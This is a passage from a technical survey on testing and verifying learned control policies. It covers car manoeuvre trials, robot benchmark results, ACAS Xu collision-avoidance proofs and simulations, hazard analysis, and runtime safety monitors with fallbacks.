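The friction in fog lies between the other two values, yet the policy did much worse in fog. Friction may have played no part in this, because the car was already rolling at 0.49 metres per second when the fog trials began. Chandra Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the fog from that of the initial speed.

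The study's search method gives better evidence about the conditions between tests. Chandra Shekar and colleagues replayed an adaptive search on the recorded results to see whether an evaluator could find the same pattern with fewer trials. The search starts with every combination of extreme values. When two tests along a grid line have different outcomes, it tries the point halfway between them. When they have the same outcome, this rule adds no test, which amounts to assuming that the points between them share that outcome. Later stages test the middle of the grid and trace the edges of passing regions.

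The search stopped after 631 trials. It had tried every value on every axis, so per-axis coverage was 100 percent, and it had found 181 of the 195 accepted trials. The other 14 lay in two sparse passing regions, both with counter-steering at 75 degrees. At a steering speed of 14 metres per second, 12 of 96 trials passed, and at 18, two did. The search ran 36 trials in the first region, and all of them failed. A random choice of 36 of those 96 trials would have had about a 0.2 percent chance of missing all 12 passes, so the search missed them because of which trials it chose, not how many it ran.

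The search missed a few passes among many failures, which endangers nobody, but it could likewise miss an isolated failure region of the same shape in a policy that usually passes. Pairwise coverage would have given some warning, because the search never tried a steering speed of 18 metres per second with a counter-steering angle of 90 degrees.

The two settings also interact. Delaying the counter-steer helped at 10 metres per second but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6. An evaluator who varied one setting at a time could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

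The results also depended on the requirement. The simulation software's score allowed an error of 25 degrees and kept measuring after the controller had handed over. By that score, 18 metres per second with 105 degrees was the best combination, with 54.2 percent success. Under the stricter requirement, every trial at that combination failed because the car typically turned only about 158 degrees and coasted through the rest.

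### Interpolation and extrapolation in reinforcement learning

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) compared performance inside and outside the training range on six simulated tasks, including a pole on a cart and a one-legged hopping robot. In each task they varied two or three physical quantities, such as mass and friction. They trained policies at fixed default values, on random values from a box around the defaults, or on more extreme values outside the box.

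"Interpolation" in their results means training and testing on random values from the same box. "Extrapolation" combines three cases in which the test conditions differ from the training conditions. The success rates for two standard training algorithms, A2C and PPO, were:

| | Default values | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, all six tasks | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO, all six tasks | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
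| PPO, hopping robot only | 85.5% | 39.7% | 10.4% |

On average, policies did nearly as well across the box as at a single point, and clearly worse outside it. The hopping robot was an exception, but the first two columns describe different policies, and the one trained on the whole box may have been poor everywhere in it. The robot's low interpolation score therefore does not show that a policy passed at two points and failed between them.

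Newer protocols separate interpolation from extrapolation more carefully. Benad and colleagues train on 20 sampled conditions, then test on 20 others from inside the range and 20 from outside. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, another 2025 paper, adds a mixed case in which one condition lies inside its training range and the other outside. *Chain-of-Action* (2025) trains a robot to press a button using 100 demonstrations, then tests it at 50 positions inside their range and 50 outside. The positions outside were harder. These designs can show that policies interpolate better than they extrapolate, but their averages can still hide narrow regions where a policy fails.

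### Robot policies that see and read

Benchmarks for vision-language-action models (VLAs) report much larger drops, but most of them occur outside the training range. The standard tests in LIBERO, the set of simulated robot tasks that Q-DEG used, repeat the training tasks with slightly different starting positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that scores above 90 percent may therefore reflect interpolation within a narrow neighbourhood. When they moved objects further, success rates for OpenVLA and π₀ collapsed beyond a displacement of 0.2 units. The stronger π₀.₅ still succeeded sometimes at displacements up to about 0.4.

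Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven aspects of the tasks, including the camera, the arm's starting pose and the light. Some changes were large. The camera could move to twice its normal distance, for example, or by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. Success rates for three of the VLAs were:

| Policy | Standard tasks | Camera moved | Arm's starting pose changed | Light changed |
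|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| π₀-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% |

Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from varied scenes. This raised the success rate from 55.6 to 92.8 percent in tests with the camera moved, which suggests that the main problem had been the narrow range of camera positions in training. In tests with the arm's starting pose changed, the rate rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66.0 percent for changed starting poses, compared with 46.2 percent for the best policy in the 2025 benchmark results.

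When Fei and colleagues applied two changes at once to OpenVLA-OFT, it succeeded less often than expected from its results with each change alone, assuming the changes acted independently. If a policy passes one test with the camera moved and another with the light changed, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will pass with both changes.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, point out that the changes in LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO fall outside the training range, and they design tests that stay inside it. Their main evidence comes from CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm attempts chains of five tasks. In training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always places them in the same positions. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range, X-VLA, a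 recent VLA, completed an average of 3.14 tasks per chain, down from 4.17. The averages for two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50 tasks.

If the five tasks are equally hard and independent, X-VLA's drop means its success rate per task fell from about 94 to 85 percent, so its failure rate more than doubled. This is the best evidence here that a policy can fail at untested conditions inside its training range. However, it is not a clean interpolation failure, because the official test uses only one set of positions, so the new ones do not lie between two known passes. The test also takes place in a table scene that the policies never saw in training.

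Smaller changes had almost no effect. Jiang and colleagues also redrew LIBERO's starting positions from its own narrow range and ran each of three policies 10,000 times. Success changed by less than one percentage point. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, from 2025, found that π₀'s performance on a dish-cleaning task fell only from 87 to 85 percent when the researchers randomised the objects' positions. With 50 trials, a difference that small could easily be chance. Three other policies scored between 14 and 36 percent on the same task.

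The width of the range of conditions seems to matter even when training is varied. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) gradually widened the range of object positions from small shifts to the whole workspace, and SmolVLA, a small VLA, increasingly failed to pick up the object named in the instruction. Its movements stayed smooth but often went to the wrong place, so smooth motion doesn't show that the policy is close to succeeding.

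*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, also varies the strength of each disturbance, testing seven VLAs under 22 disturbances at three strengths each. Success rates fell from 79 to 97 percent on undisturbed tasks to between 39.68 and 62.68 percent on disturbed ones. Many declines were gradual. For example, with motion blur of 5, 9 and 15 pixels, π₀.₅ kept 67.0, 35.6 and 0.5 percent of its normal success rate. Delaying the robot's actions by more steps made all seven policies worse.

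A few policies did slightly better at a stronger setting than at a weaker one, which could indicate failures between passing conditions. Chen and colleagues caution that such small reversals may be chance. Each success rate comes from 200 runs, and when the rates are near 50 percent, two of them can easily differ by several percentage points by chance. The 200 runs consist of five runs on each of 40 tasks, so a sharp failure on one task at the middle setting would change the overall rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

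The VLA results therefore suggest that a pass usually carries over to very similar conditions, at least on average. How much conditions can change before the policy starts to fail varies greatly between policies and depends on which quantity changes. Nobody has shown how to predict this margin from a benchmark score.

### Settling it for one policy

For a particular policy, only a proof can settle the question, either by finding a valid L for the whole closed loop or by verifying the regions between the tests. Without a proof, an evaluator can still estimate how often the inference fails, for example by running the policy at random points inside grid cells whose corners all passed. If 300 such runs all pass, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that failures occupy less than 1 percent of the cells' total volume. In the bump example, 300 random tests would almost certainly find the failure,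 but if the bump were only 0.001 wide, they would miss it 74 percent of the time.

The margins from these runs are more informative than the passes. The evaluator can predict the margin at each new point by interpolating between the corners and compare the prediction with the result. If the corners pass with margins of at least 0.5 and no prediction is wrong by more than 0.02, a failure would require an error at least 25 times larger than any observed. This makes broad failure regions unlikely, but the policy could still fail in a region that contains no test point, even if every prediction were exact.

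Pairs of runs that start almost identically can show where differences grow instead of shrinking. Those areas need more tests, as do the places where a controller switches phase or a robot makes contact. An optimiser can search all of these areas for failures between conditions where the policy has already passed.

Simple experiments could resolve the ambiguous cases above. For G-Maneuver, the evaluator would fix the two policy settings and repeat the fog trials from a standstill. For a VLA, the evaluator would find two block positions at which it reliably succeeds, then move the block between them in small steps, running several trials at each step. A drop in success rate between the two positions would be a genuine interpolation failure, which an average over random positions cannot reveal.

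## What each method found and missed on one collision-avoidance controller

When a method finds no failure, the evaluator needs to know what the method could have missed. One way to find out is to run several methods on the same policy and compare their results. The neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, are a good case because researchers have simulated them, searched them for failures and tried to prove them safe.

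### The table and the 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Once a second, it gives its own aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second).

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes an early prototype that looked up the advisory in a table. The table has seven axes: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It stores five scores at each of 120 million grid points and takes up more than 2 GB, which is too much for certified aircraft computers.

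Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories, so only one has to run for each state. The public versions, now a standard benchmark, each have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons.

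The first evidence came from simulating 10 million encounters with noisy sensors. A near mid-air collision, here called a collision, occurs when aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally without enough vertical separation. The first set of 45 networks had about 25 percent more collisions than the table. Julian and colleagues then changed the training data, and the final networks had about 1,450 collisions to the table's 1,470. That difference could be chance, but simulation had revealed the first networks' higher collision rate and helped to reduce it.

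### Ten properties of a single output

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of ReLU networks, and tested it on the controller's 45 networks. They wrote ten properties, each restricting a network's output over a range of inputs. None of the properties describes what happens after the aircraft starts to turn.

Proving a property of a network's output can reveal little about whether the aircraft will collide, as Property 3 shows. It applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying almost straight at each other, the own aircraft at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. It requires that the network not output "clear of conflict", and the tool proved that this holds for all 42 networks checked. But at those speeds the aircraft meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn would move the own aircraft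 sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. If the two are at the same altitude, they will collide whatever the network outputs.

Breaking a property does not necessarily endanger the aircraft. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues accepted this because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. They did not determine whether following the advisories prevents collisions.

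The proof tool also ran out of time on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, so its result was "unknown". *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) later reported an input that violates the property, found by a search that tried 150 random samples at a time.

Verification tools have since become much faster. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, while *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed 116 seconds for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still included the same ten properties, applied to various networks to make 186 checks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) goes further by bounding the probability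 of violating property 2, but this too concerns a single output.

### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop under ideal conditions. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the own aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Each run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range. The own aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

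Their method rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before passing them to the networks. The rounded policy has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can simply run the networks on them instead of reasoning about individual neurons. The method then applies backward reachability to the collisions:

1. Take a small set of collision states and assume which advisory the aircraft was following.
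2. Calculate where both aircraft were one second earlier. This calculation is exact because the turn rate is known.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set. Keep only the states in which a network outputs the assumed advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the rounded policy cannot reach this set of collisions. If one has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it is a valid starting point for a run that ends in a collision.
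5. Replay any such run with the original, unrounded networks. If the aircraft do not collide, use a finer grid and try again.

Bak and Tran first rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and heading to 1.5 degrees. Four squares cover the collision circle, and there are 11 ranges of own speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, five possible advisories and two cases for altitude. This gives

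4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks.

### Two of the collisions

In one collision, the own aircraft flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots) and an intruder approaches from behind at the same altitude at 1,100 feet per second (652 knots). If the own aircraft continued straight ahead, the intruder would cross behind it and pass about 4,260 feet to its right, according to the positions and speeds that Bak and Tran published. Instead, the policy commands a right turn for 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

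A test of single outputs could easily accept all of those advisories, since a right turn is not obviously wrong when an aircraft is approaching from behind and to the left. A comparison of total collisions with and without the system could also miss the problem because, as Bak and Tran point out, a system can prevent many collisions overall and still cause others.

In another collision, the intruder is much slower, at 390 feet per second, and starts ahead of the own aircraft and to its right. The policy turns the own aircraft left for 86 seconds, until the intruder is directly behind it. In the next second, the intruder's direction changes by only 1.3 degrees, but its numerical value jumps from −179.3 to 179.4. The policy immediately switches from weak left to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are 471 feet apart.

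Bak and Tran think the jump is the likely cause, and the trace supports this, because the own aircraft would have stayed about 700 feet from the intruder if it had continued its weak left turn. But the jump does not always change the advisory. In the first collision, the direction also passed through 180 degrees, and the output remained weak right. An evaluator could check for this weakness directly, because −180 and 180 degrees describe the same encounter, so a network should give both the same scores. This would be a useful property of a single output, and none of the original ten covers it.

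### What the proof covers

Most of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove the controller safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They halved the rounding steps for position and speed, which gave about 3.7 million partitions. The method ruled out a collision in all of them after 32 minutes on a large server.

The proof holds only for the rounded policy, which gives the same advisory for every state in a grid cell, while the original networks may give different advisories within a cell. Finer rounding does not remove this limit, because the procedure stops as soon as it proves the rounded policy safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that such methods analyze a substitute system. One answer is to install the rounding step in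 the aircraft, so that the proof applies to the policy in use. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, usually with a small loss in performance.

Like the FABRIC proofs, this proof can miss unsafe states between time steps. It checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide collision circle between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets it starts from, but the published proof does not do this.

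The proof assumes ideal conditions, so it may not hold in real flight, where sensor noise, slow pilots and turning intruders make the policy's task harder. The collisions are more convincing because the policy failed even without these difficulties. However, they do not show that compressing the table caused the fault, because Bak and Tran report no runs of the same encounters with the original table.

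### What 300 million simulations found

Bak and Tran then tested how well random simulation finds the collisions under the same ideal assumptions. They drew starting speeds and angles uniformly from the whole operating range and simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million runs with the aircraft at the same altitude. They did the same for aircraft that start at different altitudes and lose vertical separation during the run.

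| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a collision found by working backwards | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

At the same altitude, simulation was enough to show that the policy was unsafe, since about one run in 88,000 ended in a collision. But the collisions were all similar. The own aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998, and no intruder was slower than 928. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two aircraft's speeds, but the paper's figures are clear.) The backward search found the collision with an intruder at 390 feet per second, which 150 million random runs had missed.

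With changing altitude, most batches would have found nothing. If collisions occur independently at an average of 0.07 per batch, the probability of a batch with none is

e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.93.

An evaluator who ran one batch would therefore have a 93 percent chance of seeing no failure. After 1.5 million passes, the usual statistical conclusion, with 95 percent confidence, would be that the failure rate is below about two per million. That would be correct, since the measured rate was about 0.05 per million, but it would be wrong to conclude that the policy never causes a collision.

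Measuring coverage would not have revealed the collision risk to the evaluator either. Suppose the evaluator divides the starting conditions into bins of 100 feet per second for each speed, 30 degrees for each angle and 27 seconds for the time to loss of vertical separation. That makes 11 × 12 × 12 × 12 × 5 = 95,040 bins, with an average of almost 16 runs in each. A single batch would almost certainly cover every bin, but 93 percent of batches would contain no collision.

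These rates are weak evidence of how often the policy would fail in service. A uniform distribution makes an encounter between a 68-knot aircraft and a 652-knot intruder as likely as one at any other pair of speeds, but such encounters should be rare in real traffic. In every simulated collision at the same altitude, the intruder flew faster than airliners normally cruise. The earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues used a model of real encounters and had a higher collision rate, about 145 per million, but they included sensor noise. Bak and Tran note that such results do not show whether the noise or the policy caused a collision.

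The failure at 964.1 feet per second is also very marginal, since the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same altitude, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. About 6.8 million of the random runs with changing altitude had own speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and none ended in a collision. The failure region at those speeds therefore exists but is probably tiny under a uniform distribution.

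### Other analyses of these and related networks

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) had already applied forward reachability to the ACAS Xu networks. It fixed the speeds at 700 feet per second for the own aircraft and 600 for the intruder, and started the intruder 8,000 feet away at the same altitude. After 12 days, the tool had proved the policy safe from 90.3 percent of the starting states. It could not decide the other 9.7 percent, which may lead to collisions or may only look unsafe because the computed sets are too large. It could prove only about 75 percent of the states safe where the intruder approached from ahead and to one side. Unlike Bak and Tran's proof, these results cover the unrounded networks and the time between advisories.

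Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) reported safety proofs for two simplified systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. According to Bak and Tran, the horizontal proof fixed the aircraft's own speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method took about a minute to prove the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds, again with rounding. The collisions elsewhere in the envelope show that a proof at one pair of speeds does not establish safety at others.

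For networks that give vertical advisories, Teuber and colleagues came closer to mapping the whole failure region. They analysed every encounter with an intruder in level flight, within set ranges of height, vertical speed and time, and placed no limit on how long the system runs. They divided the problem into eight cases by previous advisory. The policy was safe in two cases and unsafe in the other six, which each had between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions containing counterexamples. Listing all the regions for one unsafe case took about four to five and a half hours. In one example, the policy told a climbing aircraft to descend, and a collision followed six seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, a less complete search found counterexamples in the two safe cases as well. The analysis left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

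Other researchers avoid the problem by changing the design. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare a network's advisory with the table at every grid point and store a correction wherever they differ. In their best designs for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the network alone matched at least 97 percent of the table. The corrected system is guaranteed to agree with the table at the grid points but not between them, and it would reproduce any mistakes in the table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, use no network and instead compress the table without loss into a data structure that also allows properties to be checked exactly.

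### What a fair contest would need

Bak and Tran's comparison favours their own method in one respect. They searched for fast-aircraft collisions by restricting the own aircraft's speed, at one point to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The simulations covered the whole speed range, so only one run in 22 fell in that band. A fair comparison would let every method focus on the same part of the envelope for the same computing time.

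Uniform random sampling is also the weakest form of testing. A falsification tool could use the smallest distance between the aircraft as its margin and search for ways to reduce it. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues applied to other ACAS X prototypes, could be modified to search for the most likely collisions. Estimating the collision rate would require importance sampling and a realistic model of traffic. Bak and Tran tested none of these alternatives, so their results do not show that working backwards is better than a well-guided search.

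The contest would also need to fix the policy, the starting states and the definition of a collision, including whether collisions between the one-second checks count. *Closing the Loop* (2026) is a partial model, since it compares verification tools on nine closed-loop problems and gives each tool the same starting sets and requirements. A contest on ACAS Xu could add falsification and simulation, and score each method on the variety of collisions it finds, how much of the envelope it correctly proves safe and how much it leaves undecided. The organisers could also mix policies with planted failure regions and policies already proved safe, without telling the competitors which were which.

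## Conditions outside the envelope and dimensions nobody listed

In all the analyses of ACAS Xu, researchers took the list of conditions as given. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, so their results do not apply to an intruder that turns. Coverage scores have the same limit, since a grid over speed and altitude can reach 100 percent without a single test in icing conditions. The value of a full score therefore depends on the choice of axes and their ranges.

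### Choosing the axes

Developers usually start with a hazard analysis. One common method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts list the accidents they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, and examine each control action in turn. They ask whether harm could follow if the controller

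- omits the action when the system needs it;
- takes it when it is unsafe;
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

They then work out what could lead the controller to make each mistake. On HAP-ALPHA, for example, failing to reduce thrust is dangerous close to the maximum speed. The policy might make this mistake because the airspeed reading is too low, which could happen if ice blocks the probe. This gives the evaluator two new axes, icing and airspeed sensor error. The method works for a neural network because nobody has to understand the network's internals, but it finds only what the analysts think of.

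ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as when a working camera system fails to recognise an overturned lorry. Developers look for the conditions that set off such behaviour, called triggering conditions, then change the design or restrict the vehicle's use to deal with those they find. They also have to argue that the risk from hazardous scenarios nobody has identified is acceptably low.

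A long list of candidate axes soon makes a grid too large, and sensitivity analysis helps to shorten it. The evaluator varies the candidates in simulation and calculates how much of the variation in the margin m each one explains. For a candidate x, the first-order index is

S = (variance of the average m at each value of x) / (variance of m).

This index can be zero for a quantity that affects the margin. Suppose HAP-ALPHA carries a payload on its left or right side and meets a gust from the left or right. The margin is 0.1 g when payload and gust are on the same side and 0.5 g when they are on opposite sides. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average margin is 0.3 g whichever side the payload is on, so S is zero for the payload, and likewise for the gust. An evaluator who dropped both axes would miss all the variation in the margin. The total-effect index, which measures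 the share of the variance that remains once every other candidate is known, is 1 for both. Neither index can rank a quantity that the simulator leaves out.

Incidents in service can reveal dimensions that nobody listed. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through field monitoring, according to its recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The recall covered only software from the 20 August release up to the 5 November release, which suggests that an update had introduced the fault.

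Another incident, on 20 April 2026, involved a combination of conditions. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, and it slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. Because the car detected the water, it would have passed a test of detection alone.

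### Estimating what is still missing

Nobody can count the conditions missing from a list, but an evaluator can estimate how often they will occur. Suppose test drivers log 1,000 unusual events in 100,000 miles and sort them into 60 kinds, such as a fallen tree or a broken traffic light. Twelve of these kinds occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War, is

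probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁/n = 12/1,000 = 1.2 percent,

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of events. To see why, set one of the 1,000 events aside at random and treat it as the next one. It is new to the other 999 only if its kind occurred once, which is true of 12 events in 1,000.

A fleet that drives a million miles a week in similar conditions would encounter about 10,000 unusual events each week. About 120 of them would be of kinds the test drivers never logged.

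A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds are missing. If eight kinds occurred exactly twice, the estimate is N₁²/(2N₂) = 12²/(2 × 8) = 9. This is a lower limit, because any number of extremely rare kinds could exist without affecting the counts.

Unlike a coverage score, these estimates do not require a complete list of axes, but they depend on how people sort the events. If every event counts as its own kind, the estimated chance that the next one is new is 100 percent. If an engineer files an icing failure under "gust", icing stays hidden. The estimates also apply only to the operational profile in which the drivers collected the log, so estimates from a summer log do not cover snow. They measure frequency, not severity, so the 1.2 percent may consist of harmless oddities or include a fatal one.

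### The simulator as a hidden condition

Every simulator omits some conditions, and each omitted condition has the same value in every run. If a simulator doesn't model ice, even ten million runs test the policy only without ice. Errors in the physics, such as the impossible tyre forces in the J-turn study, are also the same in every run. The simulator is in effect another condition, which the evaluator has tested at only one value.

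Only paired tests, which run the same conditions in simulation and in reality, can show how much this matters. Results so far vary widely. Badithela and colleagues found that simulated scores tracked a robot's real scores well in one experiment and hardly at all in another.

Similar averages do not show that a simulator predicts the right failures. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 conditions both ways:

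| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 5 | 15 |
| Passes in simulation | 15 | 165 |

Only 5 of the 20 simulated failures are real, and the simulator misses 15 of the 20 real ones, so the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is just 0.17. The simulator still looks perfectly accurate if testers compare only failure rates, because both are 10 percent. Testers often rerun simulated failures on the real machine, which shows how many are real. They also need real runs in conditions where the simulator predicted success to learn how many real failures it misses, but these runs are easy to skip because they look like wasted effort.

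Some researchers now replace the physics simulator with a world model, a network that generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. They call the property that matters "outcome preservation", meaning that the generated run must end in the same success or failure as the real one. Otherwise, the video may show the robot succeeding at a task it would have failed, which makes the policy look better than it is. In VeoEval, one of the systems they describe, a person watches and scores the generated runs. Without a real run for comparison, that person can only judge what would probably have happened.

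### Keeping the policy inside what was tested

If nobody can list every condition, the operator can restrict the policy to tested conditions. Supporters of this approach consider it necessary alongside testing, because an evaluator cannot test every condition but can test a limited envelope reasonably well and then make sure the policy stays in it.

An operator can apply some restrictions before a run. After the flood incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather-related controls to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Other conditions show up only during a run, so the machine also needs a runtime monitor, a component that tracks the policy in use and switches to a fallback when conditions fall outside the tested range.

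The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is the classic arrangement. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a switch between them. Engineers first calculate the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover. At every check, the switch determines whether the system could leave this set before the next check, whatever the capable controller does. If it could, the simple controller takes over.

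Suppose engineers have proved that a simple controller can bring HAP-ALPHA back to safe flight from any airspeed up to 12.5 metres per second, and the switch to that controller checks the speed once a second. If the speed can rise by at most 0.3 metres per second between checks, the switch has to act at 12.2, just above the normal range. If a gust can add 1 metre per second, it has to act at 11.5, and the neural network can no longer fly at the top of its envelope. The proof doesn't depend on how the network behaves, so the network could have any number of untested failure regions in speed control without putting the aircraft beyond recovery.

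This works when the danger depends on a few measured quantities, such as speed. A robot policy that uses a camera can fail because of an unusual cup, and no sensor measures how unusual a cup is. Monitors for such policies therefore look for signs of failure in the policy's own behaviour. Agia developed one with two detectors, neither of which needs examples of failure. Many robot policies plan several actions at a time and replan before they have carried them all out. One detector, STAC, compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, since large differences suggest erratic behaviour. A robot can also do the wrong thing consistently, so the other detector uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is still progressing.

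Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a small network to give each moment of a run a failure score, based on the policy's internal activity. Each training run is labelled only as a success or a failure. Earlier work labelled every moment of a failed run as a failure, although a robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when putting it in a bowl. Park and colleagues instead train the network to meet two conditions. The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful one, and within a failed run the average score must be higher after the sharpest rise than before it.

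### Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor that produces a score also needs a threshold, and conformal prediction is a popular way to set one. In the simplest version, the evaluator records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the five highest places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent per run.

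Park and colleagues use a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because scores drift even when nothing is wrong. Wan and colleagues describe another use, in monitors that predict the margin a few moments ahead. For example, if the prediction was at most 0.2 too high in 95 percent of held-out runs, the monitor can hand over whenever the predicted margin drops below 0.2.

The 5 percent guarantee covers only false alarms. The evaluator set the threshold without using any failed runs, so the guarantee does not limit the share of failures that the monitor misses. It also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, so it does not apply to the unfamiliar runs that a monitor is mainly meant to recognise.

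### How often monitors are wrong

Park and colleagues tested existing monitors on OpenVLA, a VLA that succeeded in 51 percent of its runs on a set of simulated tasks. They report balanced accuracy, which is 100 percent minus the average of the false-alarm rate and the missed-failure rate. The table shows that average for three monitors, calculated from the reported balanced accuracy. Guessing would give an average of 50 percent.

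| What the monitor measures | Tasks used to develop the monitor | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the nearest successful examples (cosine k-NN) | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| Distance from typical successful activity (Mahalanobis) | 33.0% | 48.7% |
| Estimated likelihood of the activity (LogpZO) | 34.2% | 45.5% |

STAC averaged 33.5 percent on familiar tasks. Monitors that relied on the policy's uncertainty about its next action performed close to chance throughout.

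A monitor that raised false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs and missed 43 percent of failures would have an average of 24.2 percent. With the same false-alarm rate, the 36.1 percent on new tasks would mean missing 67 percent of failures. The results come from three repetitions and vary by several percentage points, but all three monitors did worse on new tasks, and two of them did little better than chance.

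The new monitor improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the best earlier monitor of its type. It was 13.1 points more accurate than a monitor that used a vision-language model to watch the robot, and ran more than 2,000 times faster. Speed matters because slower monitors tend to detect a failure only once it is complete.

### Untested regions in the monitor and the fallback

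Critics object that restriction only moves the problem to the monitor and the fallback, which also have untested conditions. The monitors performed worst on new tasks, where the operator would need them most, and this supports the objection.

Wan and colleagues find a pattern behind such results across the methods they surveyed. Judgments become less informative about the task as they require fewer resources and are made earlier and more often, and a runtime monitor's judgments have to meet all three conditions. Formal checks such as the Simplex switch can come with guarantees, but only if the stated criteria, the measurements and the model of the machine's motion are accurate. For example, if ice blocks the airspeed probe, HAP-ALPHA's switch will act on the wrong speed.

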